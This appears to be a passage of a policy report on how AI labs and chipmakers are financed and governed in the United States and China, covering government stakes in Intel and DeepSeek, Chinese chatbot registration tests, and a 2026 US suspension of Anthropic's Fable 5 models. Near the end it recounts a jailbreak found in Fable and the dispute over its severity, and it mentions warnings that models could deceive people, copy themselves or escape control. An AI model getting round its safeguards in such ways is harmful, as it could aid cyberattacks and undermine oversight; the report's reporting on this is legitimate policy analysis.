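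Outsiders can see only part of these financial ties. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen relationships, only four of which both sides named. Amazon and Anthropic reported values for the same notes that differed by $15.7 billion. Federal Trade Commission staff warned in a January 2025 report that such partnerships could make it harder for labs to change supplier and could give cloud companies sensitive information about the labs.

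### What Washington contributes without owning anything

The federal government pays for little of this directly. Its oldest contribution is research funding from the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, which both supported machine learning for decades before it made money. Since January 2024 the foundation has also run a pilot programme that gives academics computing time, some of it donated by companies. This support is less secure than it was. The White House proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half for 2026, but Congress rejected most of the cut.

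Chip factories get much more federal support. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for grants and other incentives to manufacturers, which receive the money as they reach agreed stages of construction and production. TSMC was awarded $6.6 billion for its Arizona factories. The government later converted Intel's grants into a shareholding. The tax law of July 2025 raised the credit for investment in chip factories from 25 to 35 per cent and let companies of all kinds deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year. For a cloud company buying servers, that deduction is probably worth more than any federal AI programme, although it mostly delays tax rather than cancelling it.

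The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 recommended actions, on subjects from energy supply to the export of American AI, but no budget, since only Congress can provide one. Trump signed an order the same day to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or cost at least $500 million. The order directed agencies to exempt more of these projects from full environmental review and offer them federal land. It also directed the Commerce Department to start a programme of financial support, which could include loans and loan guarantees. The Department of Energy chose four of its sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

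Faster federal permits are of limited help, because most American data centres stand on private land, where a town or county decides what can be built and a state commission regulates the electricity supply. Federal review matters mainly when a project uses federal land or money, or affects something federally protected, such as a wetland.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, and to use it to train models for research in fields such as fusion and materials. It provided no dedicated funding and made the work subject to available funds. In December, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed agreements to take part. The government mostly contributes data and scientists that AI companies could not easily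 get elsewhere.

### Money announced and money committed

A president can help announce very large private investments at almost no public cost. On 21 January 2025, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House, a venture that planned to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Trump offered help with electricity supply but no federal money, and builders had been working on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, since 2024. Elon Musk, a rival of OpenAI, said that the partners did not have the money. By September 2025, OpenAI put the planned investment at more than $400 billion over three years.

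Some of the large sums reported in American AI are much more binding than others. For example, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion, but this was only an intention until investors had bought the shares or bonds.

| Sum | Status |
|---|---|
| $81.3 billion, Anthropic's offering | Raised in November 2026 |
| $39 billion, CHIPS Act factory incentives | Provided by Congress in 2022; paid in stages |
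| $276.2 billion, Anthropic's minimum for three cloud companies | Binding, but due only as they deliver capacity |
| $924 billion, Google's future purchases | Commitments at the end of September 2026 |
| $720–740 billion, capital spending by four companies in 2026 | Company forecasts; over $515 billion spent by September |
| $500 billion, Stargate | Announced in January 2025 |

Adding these sums together would count some money twice, because Anthropic's payments to Google help pay for data centres that are also included in Google's capital spending.

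### States, courts and voters

States compete for data centres mainly with tax breaks, much as Chinese provinces compete for AI firms. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, gave up nearly $1 billion in sales tax in the 2023 financial year. But state officials can impose conditions, and Washington has few ways to overrule them. A Texas law of June 2025 lets the grid operator cut power to large new data centres in an emergency. In Ohio, the utilities commission made new data centres in one power company's area pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they request, even if they use less, so that households do not pay for unused power lines. Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate removed the measure in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

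Courts can block a project even after local officials have approved it. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning of about 2,100 acres beside the Manassas battlefield because the county had not given proper public notice. Developers planned to build one of the world's largest groups of data centres on the rezoned land.

Voters showed the clearest resistance to data centres. On 3 November 2026 they sided against the industry in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The measures would restrict construction in various ways. Capital B found that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota (*Revolting Against Data Centers*, 2026). Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

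These votes can make the national build-out slower and more expensive, but they cannot stop it, since a developer can try another county. They also show that a president can promise little on a town's behalf. In China, a provincial government that wants a data-centre cluster, as Guizhou's did, does not have to win a local referendum first.

### Fast money, and who would bear the losses

The main strength of the American system is that a risky company can raise a great deal of money without first convincing an official, and if one investor refuses, it can ask another. Investors paid for Anthropic's losses in 2025 and saw its half-year revenue grow fourteenfold. They can also reward success far beyond the original plan, while the manager of a Chinese guidance fund has more reason to fear blame for a failure.

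That last advantage shrinks as the sums grow. Few companies can supply both tens of billions of dollars and the data centres to spend them on, and those that can are making much the same bet. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, the labs would struggle to pay for their reserved capacity just when the cloud companies most needed the income. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted revenue that it has not yet booked, but collecting it depends on its customers' ability to pay.

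Shareholders may notice a problem late. A JPMorgan specialist whom Ehsan quotes said investors care much more about earnings per share than free cash flow. Google spreads the cost of a server over six years, so most of this year's spending has yet to reduce its reported profit. Lenders watch cash more closely, which may be why the first signs of strain appeared in the bond market. A fall would also spread well beyond technology companies, because pension funds, insurers and banks hold the debt, and AI companies make up a large part of the American stock market.

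The size of that exposure creates pressure for a public backstop, a government promise to cover losses. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that federal guarantees could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres. But in October the company had asked the White House to extend the chip-factory tax credit to AI data centres and servers.

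David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout, arguing that the country had at least five major frontier labs and that others would replace any that failed. This argument is persuasive if a single lab fails through its own mistakes, but much weaker if several fail together, which is more likely when they share suppliers and lenders. In China, the finance ministry's share of any loss on the national AI fund was settled when the fund was set up. American taxpayers have no agreed share of losses, and would probably learn how much they had to cover only in the middle of a crisis.

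## Governments as shareholders in AI and chip companies

Both governments buy shares in technology companies, but as of December 2026 neither owns a large stake in a frontier lab. Chinese state investors hold small stakes in DeepSeek and Zhipu. The US government's largest holding is in the chipmaker Intel, and no AI lab is known to have given or sold shares to the US government. In the DeepSeek and Intel deals, most of the state's influence over the company comes from sources other than its shares.

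### The DeepSeek round

DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in June 2026 on unusually poor terms for most investors. Most had to put their money into a limited partnership that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, manages. They have no votes and can't sell for five years. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported these terms in *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure*, citing two people with direct knowledge of the deal. Reuters repeated the terms in *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) but could not verify them.

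The one exception was the national AI fund, which Beijing financed out of its chip fund. It bought its shares in DeepSeek directly, can vote them and is free to sell them. *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (Sun, 2026) reports that the fund invested one billion yuan and Liang invested 20 billion. The other investors included Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

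The fund's one billion yuan is about 2 per cent of the round. At DeepSeek's valuation of more than $50 billion, it buys at most about 0.3 per cent of the company, so the fund's votes cannot decide anything while Liang keeps control. The state may once have wanted more, since the Financial Times reported in May that the chip fund was in talks to lead the round. Sun calls the way the state eventually invested "murky".

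### The Intel stake

The Intel deal followed a public threat, according to *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* (Lincicome, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute. In August 2025 Trump urged Intel's board to fire its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, alleging that China had compromised him, and threatened to withhold the company's CHIPS Act money. The paper calls the allegation baseless. After Tan visited the White House, Trump dropped his attacks, and Intel agreed to issue shares in return for $8.9 billion, most of which Washington had already awarded it as grants.

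Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, gives the terms of the government's stake. The Commerce Department received 274.6 million shares at $20.74 each in return for $5.7 billion in grants, which it paid out early. Another 158.7 million shares, at $20.00 each, are held in escrow until Intel receives its payments from Secure Enclave, a Pentagon chip programme. If Intel never receives some of those payments, for any reason, the government gets half of the remaining escrow shares for nothing. Intel's shares had closed at $24.80, so the government got a discount of about 17 per cent at the expense of existing shareholders.

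The department also received warrants, which are rights to buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which manufactures chips, falls below 51 per cent. This discourages Intel from selling its factories, even if a sale would make commercial sense.

| Term | National AI fund in DeepSeek | Commerce Department in Intel |
|---|---|---|
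| What the state paid | One billion yuan (about $148 million) | $8.9 billion in grants and programme payments |
| Size of stake | At most about 0.3 per cent | 9.9 per cent, plus the warrants |
| Price | Company valued at over $50 billion; no reported discount | $20.47 a share on average, against a market price of $24.80 |
| Votes | Free to vote, but the founder has control | Must vote with the board, with a few exceptions |
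| Board seat | None reported | None |
| Exit | Can sell at any time | No sale for a year, then only through broad public offerings |
| Likely purpose | Tying a leading lab to China's own chips and investors | Keeping advanced chipmaking in American hands |

The Commerce Department can vote against the wishes of Intel's board only in a few cases, such as when a proposal would break the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

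In taking a stake in Intel, Washington also gave up some of the control that came with its earlier grants. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for the closing of the deal on 27 August lists the grant conditions that no longer apply. Intel no longer has to meet project milestones before it is paid, share cash flow above certain thresholds with the government, or follow workforce policies that go beyond the law. It still cannot spend the money on dividends or buybacks, and it still faces limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries.

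The government's stake in Intel did very well and was worth $42 billion in July 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*). It is less clear how taxpayers would collect the gain. The one-year ban on sales ended in August 2026, but a large sale would suggest that the government had lost confidence in Intel, and the share price would probably drop. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks these deals at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Patterson and Mallaby in the podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that officials give very little attention to how they will exit.

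### What each state can make the company do

Washington has little formal power over Intel, but it has promoted the company to potential customers. Mallaby, citing The New York Times, says that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called technology executives including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook and asked them to consider Intel when they next needed chips. The share agreement does not oblige anyone to comply, but Lutnick's department also runs export controls, so refusing could seem risky.

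The government has not used its position to protect jobs, which were an aim of the CHIPS Act. Mallaby estimates that Intel has cut about 15 per cent of its workforce since the deal.

Washington can do much more when a contract gives it a veto. In June 2025 it demanded a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of approving the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets the president block plant closures, among other decisions. When U.S. Steel announced that September that it would stop work at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, Lutnick phoned the chief executive to say that Trump would not allow it. Lincicome reports that the plant's old blast furnaces are running again.

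Beijing's aims for DeepSeek are less clear. Zhang argues in The Wire China that the investment aligns DeepSeek's products with the rest of the Chinese supply chain. DeepSeek's open models are used widely around the world, so the better they run on Chinese chips, the more of those chips developers will buy. Zhang points to DeepSeek's work with Huawei on its V4 models.

That is a plausible motive, but the timing suggests the stake was not necessary. Sun reports that eight Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and Cambricon, had already adapted their products to V4 by the time the round closed. DeepSeek already had reason to cooperate, since American export controls make the best Nvidia chips hard to get. The fund's stake may do more to keep the state informed and to give it a chance to invest again if DeepSeek later needs much more money.

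### China's other holds on private firms

Beijing can influence a private company without owning much of it, for example through a golden share, which Chinese rules call a "special management share". In 2021 an investment company belonging to three state bodies bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds licences for some of the group's Chinese apps. It also received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. ByteDance says the arrangement does not affect its business outside China, including TikTok. State investors took similar 1 per cent stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent in 2023.

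Cheng and Lim's count of the parent companies' owners leaves out these holdings because they are in subsidiaries. China's golden shares mainly concern what the public can read and watch, whereas the American golden share in U.S. Steel concerns factories and jobs.

Party committees are much more common. Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate party organisations, and the party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three members work. In a state-owned enterprise, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private firm, its formal role is narrower. It promotes party policy, monitors whether the company obeys the law, and organises the party members on staff. Outsiders can rarely tell how much influence a company's committee has. Some committees do little beyond holding study sessions, while others include senior executives, who can raise an official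 concern before the company commits to a decision.

Chinese executives also remember the government's crackdown on private companies between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Within two weeks Beijing stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, which would have been the world's largest up to then. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. That July the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it listed in New York. The same month, the government banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit. Alibaba's American shares lost about four-fifths of their value in two years, although a weak economy also contributed.

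Regulators did all of this without holding shares, using competition law, data-security reviews and their power over listings and licences. The leadership later tried to reassure private business, and in February 2025 Xi met entrepreneurs including Ma and Liang. But founders who watched Ant's listing collapse after one speech have good reason to anticipate what officials want.

One possible example of this caution is DeepSeek's decision in July 2026 to pause a second funding round of at least 10 billion yuan, after a transcript of remarks attributed to Liang spread online. Chinese media reported that he had described a reliance on Nvidia chips and said that China still lagged behind the United States. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that the company paused the round partly because Liang was frustrated by the leak. They mention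 no official pressure, and Bloomberg had not verified the transcript.

### Washington's growing portfolio

The American government publishes no complete list of the shares it holds. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a private think tank, is the fullest public record. In July 2026 it counted 30 deals worth $26.7 billion since January 2025, with Intel making up a third of that value. The Commerce Department took part in 17 deals, the Department of Defense in seven, the Development Finance Corporation in six and the Department of Energy in two. These add up to 32, presumably because some deals involve more than one agency.

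*When Washington Takes a Stake*, a later count by the investment bank Jefferies, puts the total at about $27.6 billion in 37 deals, with more than 80 per cent of the value in semiconductors and critical minerals. Both totals are for announced deals, some of which may never close. Roytburg finds that nine quantum-computing deals the Commerce Department announced in a single week are closer to outline terms than signed contracts. Stoll's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* reports that the department also signed letters of intent with seven companies in the AI supply chain, including the chipmaker GlobalFoundries.

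The shares often come with other terms that matter more. CFR's *How the Government Invests* describes a deal that requires the Department of Defense to buy all the magnets made by MP Materials, a rare-earth miner, for ten years above a fixed minimum price. A guaranteed customer helps a mining company much more than a shareholder who promises to be passive. In another deal, the government can force Westinghouse, which builds nuclear reactors, to list its shares if the company's value passes $30 billion.

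### Legal authority and disclosure

Of the agencies involved, only the Development Finance Corporation has clear authority from Congress to own shares, which Congress designed in 2018 for development projects abroad. The Commerce Department argues that its discretion over grants under the CHIPS Act lets it demand shares as a condition. Tierney (2025), in *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, doubts this, because the act authorised grants and Congress did not adopt an amendment from Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren that would have required equity. Tierney also cites the lawyer Peter Harrell, who thinks the government has at least an arguable right to take stakes on a much larger scale than it has in the past.

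In March 2026 an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued the company's directors and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the US government's stake in Intel. The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026) summarises his complaint, which alleges that Intel gave away $11 billion in stock for no meaningful consideration, under extortionate threats. In April the Commerce Department moved the case from Delaware's business court to a federal court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Intel had warned investors that a court or a later government might find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

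The gaps in disclosure are clearer than the legal position. Private companies such as Vulcan Elements, which makes magnets, file nothing with the securities regulator, so the public must rely on announcements. Under federal budget rules, a share purchase counts as spending and there is almost no way to record a gain, so the $33 billion paper profit on Intel appears in no budget document.

In 2008 Congress gave the bank rescue fund a special inspector general, an oversight panel and regular audits. The government's current portfolio has none of these. Roytburg also reports that purchases of Intel shares through accounts in Trump's own name began in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says Trump's children manage the assets in a trust.

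A House bill would create a legal framework for the US government's existing stakes. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would create a Treasury account for defence investments, limit the size of any one stake, and require reviews for conflicts of interest. These are sensible rules for future defence deals, but they would not produce a complete record of what the government already owns.

### Proposals for public stakes in AI labs

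The idea of taking shares in the AI labs themselves came partly from OpenAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that Sam Altman had been pitching a government stake to officials in private, and that OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. On 2 June Sanders announced a much tougher version, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in shares. The fund would hold votes and board seats and pay dividends to the public. Three days later Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called a partnership with the public "a beautiful thing".

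By early July OpenAI had made its offer more specific. Every leading American developer would put 5 per cent of its shares into a common fund, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*, which relays a Financial Times report. The fund would be modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. OpenAI's own contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American.

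Even a larger fund would not replace many lost wages. Mallaby calculates that 5 per cent of the 12 biggest AI companies, including giants such as Apple, would be worth a one-time sum of a little under $20,000 for every American under 18. Alaska's fund took six years to make its first payment, and last year's dividend was about $1,000 a person.

Anthropic stayed out of these talks, although Trump had named it as a candidate, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). It has proposed sharing the gains through investment accounts for all citizens, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens, as Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* notes. These accounts would not require the government to own shares in Anthropic.

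In July a person familiar with the 5 per cent plan called the talks very preliminary, and Axios judged that a deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the labs have no CHIPS Act grants to convert. Jefferies gave the more ambitious proposals little chance of becoming law soon. No agreement was known to have been reached by early December. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November also raised the cost of taking part. At its first-day closing value, 5 per cent of the company would be worth about $87 billion, and public shareholders whose holdings were diluted could sue, as Paisner did.

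### Disputes over the American label

Lincicome calls this "state corporatism" rather than capitalism. Companies could usually decline the support that earlier governments offered. Now the government has a financial interest in a particular company's success, often after threatening that company, and has set no date for selling its stake. Lincicome expects investors to put money into companies the government favours instead of better ones.

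Tierney, a law professor writing from the left, has almost the opposite complaint. The government put $8.9 billion into Intel and then promised to vote as management wished, so the public took on the risk without gaining any control. In this view, the state was always present in American markets, though politicians pretended otherwise. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Lincoln administration gave railway builders money and land. Later, the Navy and the Justice Department made Westinghouse, General Electric and Marconi pool their patents, which led to the creation of the Radio Corporation of America.

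These cases show that Washington has often shaped industries, but they are weaker precedents for owning shares. By about 2013, it had sold even the large stakes it took in the financial crisis, including about 60 per cent of General Motors.

Lincicome and Tierney can both be right because they have different deals in mind. The fear that the government will run companies fits U.S. Steel, while the complaint that it pays companies without running them fits Intel. The word "corporatism" suggests force, so it describes Intel and U.S. Steel better than OpenAI, which took its offer to the government.

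"State capitalism", in the broad sense, is still a fair name for what Washington does in chips and minerals. The legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Angela Zhang call the American version "lawless state capitalism", which is more precise about what distinguishes it, though a court could still find the Intel deal lawful. The US government holds no shares in the AI labs, so shareholdings can't justify applying the label to them.

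### When the owner is also the regulator

Zhang's main objection to public stakes in labs is that they create a conflict of interest. A government that owns part of a lab may hesitate to restrict it over safety, competition or content, because a restriction lowers the value of its own shares. The sums could be large enough to influence its decisions. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* calculates that a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion.

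The timing of OpenAI's offer makes this worry more concrete. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* points out that the offer became public days after Washington had delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If the government took the stake, the officials who decide when a model may go on sale would also be affecting the value of a public asset. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the labs may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things. Altman's stated reason is that the public should share in the profits. Both motives could be real. The talks had reportedly been going on for over a year before the delay.

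A government that owns shares in a company has a reason to regulate it gently, even if it has no votes, because it gains when the share price rises. CSIS argues that Intel's deal eases fears of political interference because the government gets no board seat and must vote with the board. These terms limit the government's control over Intel, but they don't remove its financial interest in Intel's success. Lutnick's calls on Intel's behalf are evidence that the government can promote a company even when its stake comes with such terms.

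Altman's plan to take the same percentage of equity from every leading lab would solve part of the problem, because the government would have less reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic. But it would still profit from light regulation of the whole group, and new companies outside the fund would compete with firms that the public partly owned.

A better reply is that the government already has a financial interest in the labs' success. It takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax, a much larger claim than a 5 per cent shareholding. Unlike a private investor, it also bears much of the cost if a dangerous model causes harm. These points weaken the objection but don't remove it, because young labs with large losses pay little tax. Any tax lost to a new safety rule would also be hard to see, whereas a fall in the value of the public fund would be reported the same day.

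Sanders would use ownership to make the companies more careful, since public directors could vote against a risky release. But the fund would also pay dividends, and recipients might come to resent caution that reduced their payments. David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, warns of a "corporate-government fusion" that could end in Chinese-style social control, and he worries about what a Democratic administration would do with the shares.

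Separating the government's role as shareholder from its role as regulator would help most. Hillman imagines a fund whose managers are somewhat insulated from politics, though he concedes that this may be too much to expect. The Senate bill's conflict-of-interest reviews are weaker protection if they cover only officials' private interests, because the government itself has a conflict when it owns shares in companies it regulates.

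The Chinese state's stake in DeepSeek is too small to create much of a financial conflict of interest. If DeepSeek doubled in value, the national fund would gain one billion yuan, which is trivial for the state. Golden shares are meant to tighten supervision, and the campaign of 2020 to 2022 showed that Beijing would accept huge losses for investors. Beijing's conflict of interest is more likely to be strategic. If Zhang is right that officials want DeepSeek's models to create demand for Chinese chips, they would be reluctant to hold back a model that succeeded in creating that demand.

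## Who can stop a model from being released

A company in China must register a public chatbot with the internet regulator before launching it, and the regulator can refuse. No American law requires such approval. But in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic had to withdraw both worldwide. Since then American officials have helped decide who gets the most capable models first, under a framework they have not published.

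### Registering a chatbot in China

A Chinese lab that wants to offer a new model to the public must follow the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. Both require registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and officials apply that description to almost any public chatbot.

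The lab files details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, which has 30 working days to accept a complete application. Registering the chatbot itself takes much more work. The lab sends the regulator's provincial office a security self-assessment, an account of its training data, a list of blocked keywords, and the questions it used to test the model. Officials then question the model themselves, and the national office makes the final decision. It had registered 302 generative services by the end of 2024.

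A technical standard of February 2024 explains how to carry out the self-assessment, and a national standard with the same approach replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of them. The lab draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The lab also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse 95 per cent of those it is asked. Another 500 questions test whether the model is too cautious, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these.

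The rules set no firm deadline for registering a chatbot. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one company in Hangzhou failed its first attempt without getting a clear reason. It asked other companies for advice and passed on its second try, after a process that took months. A lab therefore knows what to submit but can't be sure what officials will ask.

Research, internal business use and services offered only abroad are exempt. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model can use a simpler local procedure. The rules cover services, so they do not clearly apply to a lab that only publishes model weights.

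Since September 2025, the lab has had to put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about content that seems to be AI-generated. A user can ask for content without the visible label, but the lab must then keep a record for at least six months.

The fines are small for a large company. A company that breaks the algorithm rules and refuses to correct the problem faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Since January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan for the most serious failures to stop banned content. Suspension is a bigger threat. Regulators can order a service offline, and app stores will remove it.

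### Political content and catastrophic risks

Eight of the 31 risks in the 2024 standard concern "core socialist values", the party's official moral and political code. They include subversion, separatism and damage to the country's image, but also terrorism and pornography. Nine more concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial law, personal rights and accuracy. A lab must write at least 50 questions on each of the first eight risks, so these may account for as few as 400 of the 2,000 questions.

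Politics matters more than that share suggests. The questions that a model must not refuse cover China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects, so a model cannot pass by refusing every political question. According to the Financial Times, many of the officials' own questions were about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping. Political answers are probably the most common worry for a lab that is otherwise well prepared.

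The 2024 standard also told labs to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But none of these is a separate item among the 31 risks, so a lab can meet the numerical requirements without measuring these dangers.

China has addressed such dangers mostly through guidance. Its national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The revision warns that people could lose control of advanced AI and that models could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends that humans keep the ability to intervene. The framework has no legal force and does not set a capability level at which a lab must hold a model back.

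China may later adopt binding rules. On 3 November 2026 the state planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the registration rules do not. The announcement does not mean that a law is close, because the State Council put a general AI law on its legislative plans in 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it in 2025. But it fits a change of tone, as the party journal Qiushi warned the same month that frontier models could escape human control.

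### The American voluntary review

An American lab does not need federal registration to launch a chatbot. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets it volunteer its most capable models for review (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The order told several departments to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The model's developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model to strengthen their cybersecurity.

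The law firm Fenwick points out that the public may wait longer than 30 days, since public release usually comes after partners get access. An earlier proposal allowed 90 days. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that Trump put off signing a similar order in May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

The White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", in a social media post quoted by PBS News. Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. This limits what officials can claim to do under that section, but it does not stop them from using powers that Congress has given them. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

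The voluntary design has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers could decline to take part, that the criteria could be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that a government store of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

### Nineteen days without Fable

In early June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model for the general public, alongside Mythos 5, a version for selected organisations. Anthropic says that before the launch it worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, who spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards.

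At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American, so it switched off both models for everyone.

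The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. A researcher at Amazon, Anthropic's investor and supplier, had found one in Fable, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said it was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw in the model or withdraw it, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. According to the statement, those flaws were minor and already known, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find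 them too. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and argued that applying the same standard to every lab would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned on 1 July. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

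The government could stop the model with one letter because Anthropic sold access to it and ran it on computers the company controlled. The same letter would have done little to stop an open-weight model, which people could already have copied. Jernite and colleagues argue more broadly that because access to leading American models runs through a few companies, pressure on one or two of them quickly affects everyone who depends on them.

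### When does using a model count as exporting it?

Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public notice. It had often used these letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

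The main legal problem is that nothing clearly crossed a border. A model's weights could count as controlled technology, but Anthropic's weights stayed on its own servers while customers sent questions and received answers. However, export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This could justify restrictions on foreign employees who handle the weights, although they might include researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

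Commerce could also argue that the model's answers are themselves exports. Under the rules, controlled technology includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled. An answer that helps build such a tool might therefore qualify. A recipe or a marketing plan does not, so this argument supports a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. Export controls have not traditionally covered the use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it.

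Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The Harvard Law Review finds his choice of rule odd, because it covers military intelligence work by a defined set of users. The letter covered every foreigner in the world, including Canadians and Anthropic's foreign staff in California. The government can reply that a company unable to check nationality cannot keep out a Russian intelligence officer either. That is a reasonable practical argument, but it would apply to nearly every online service.

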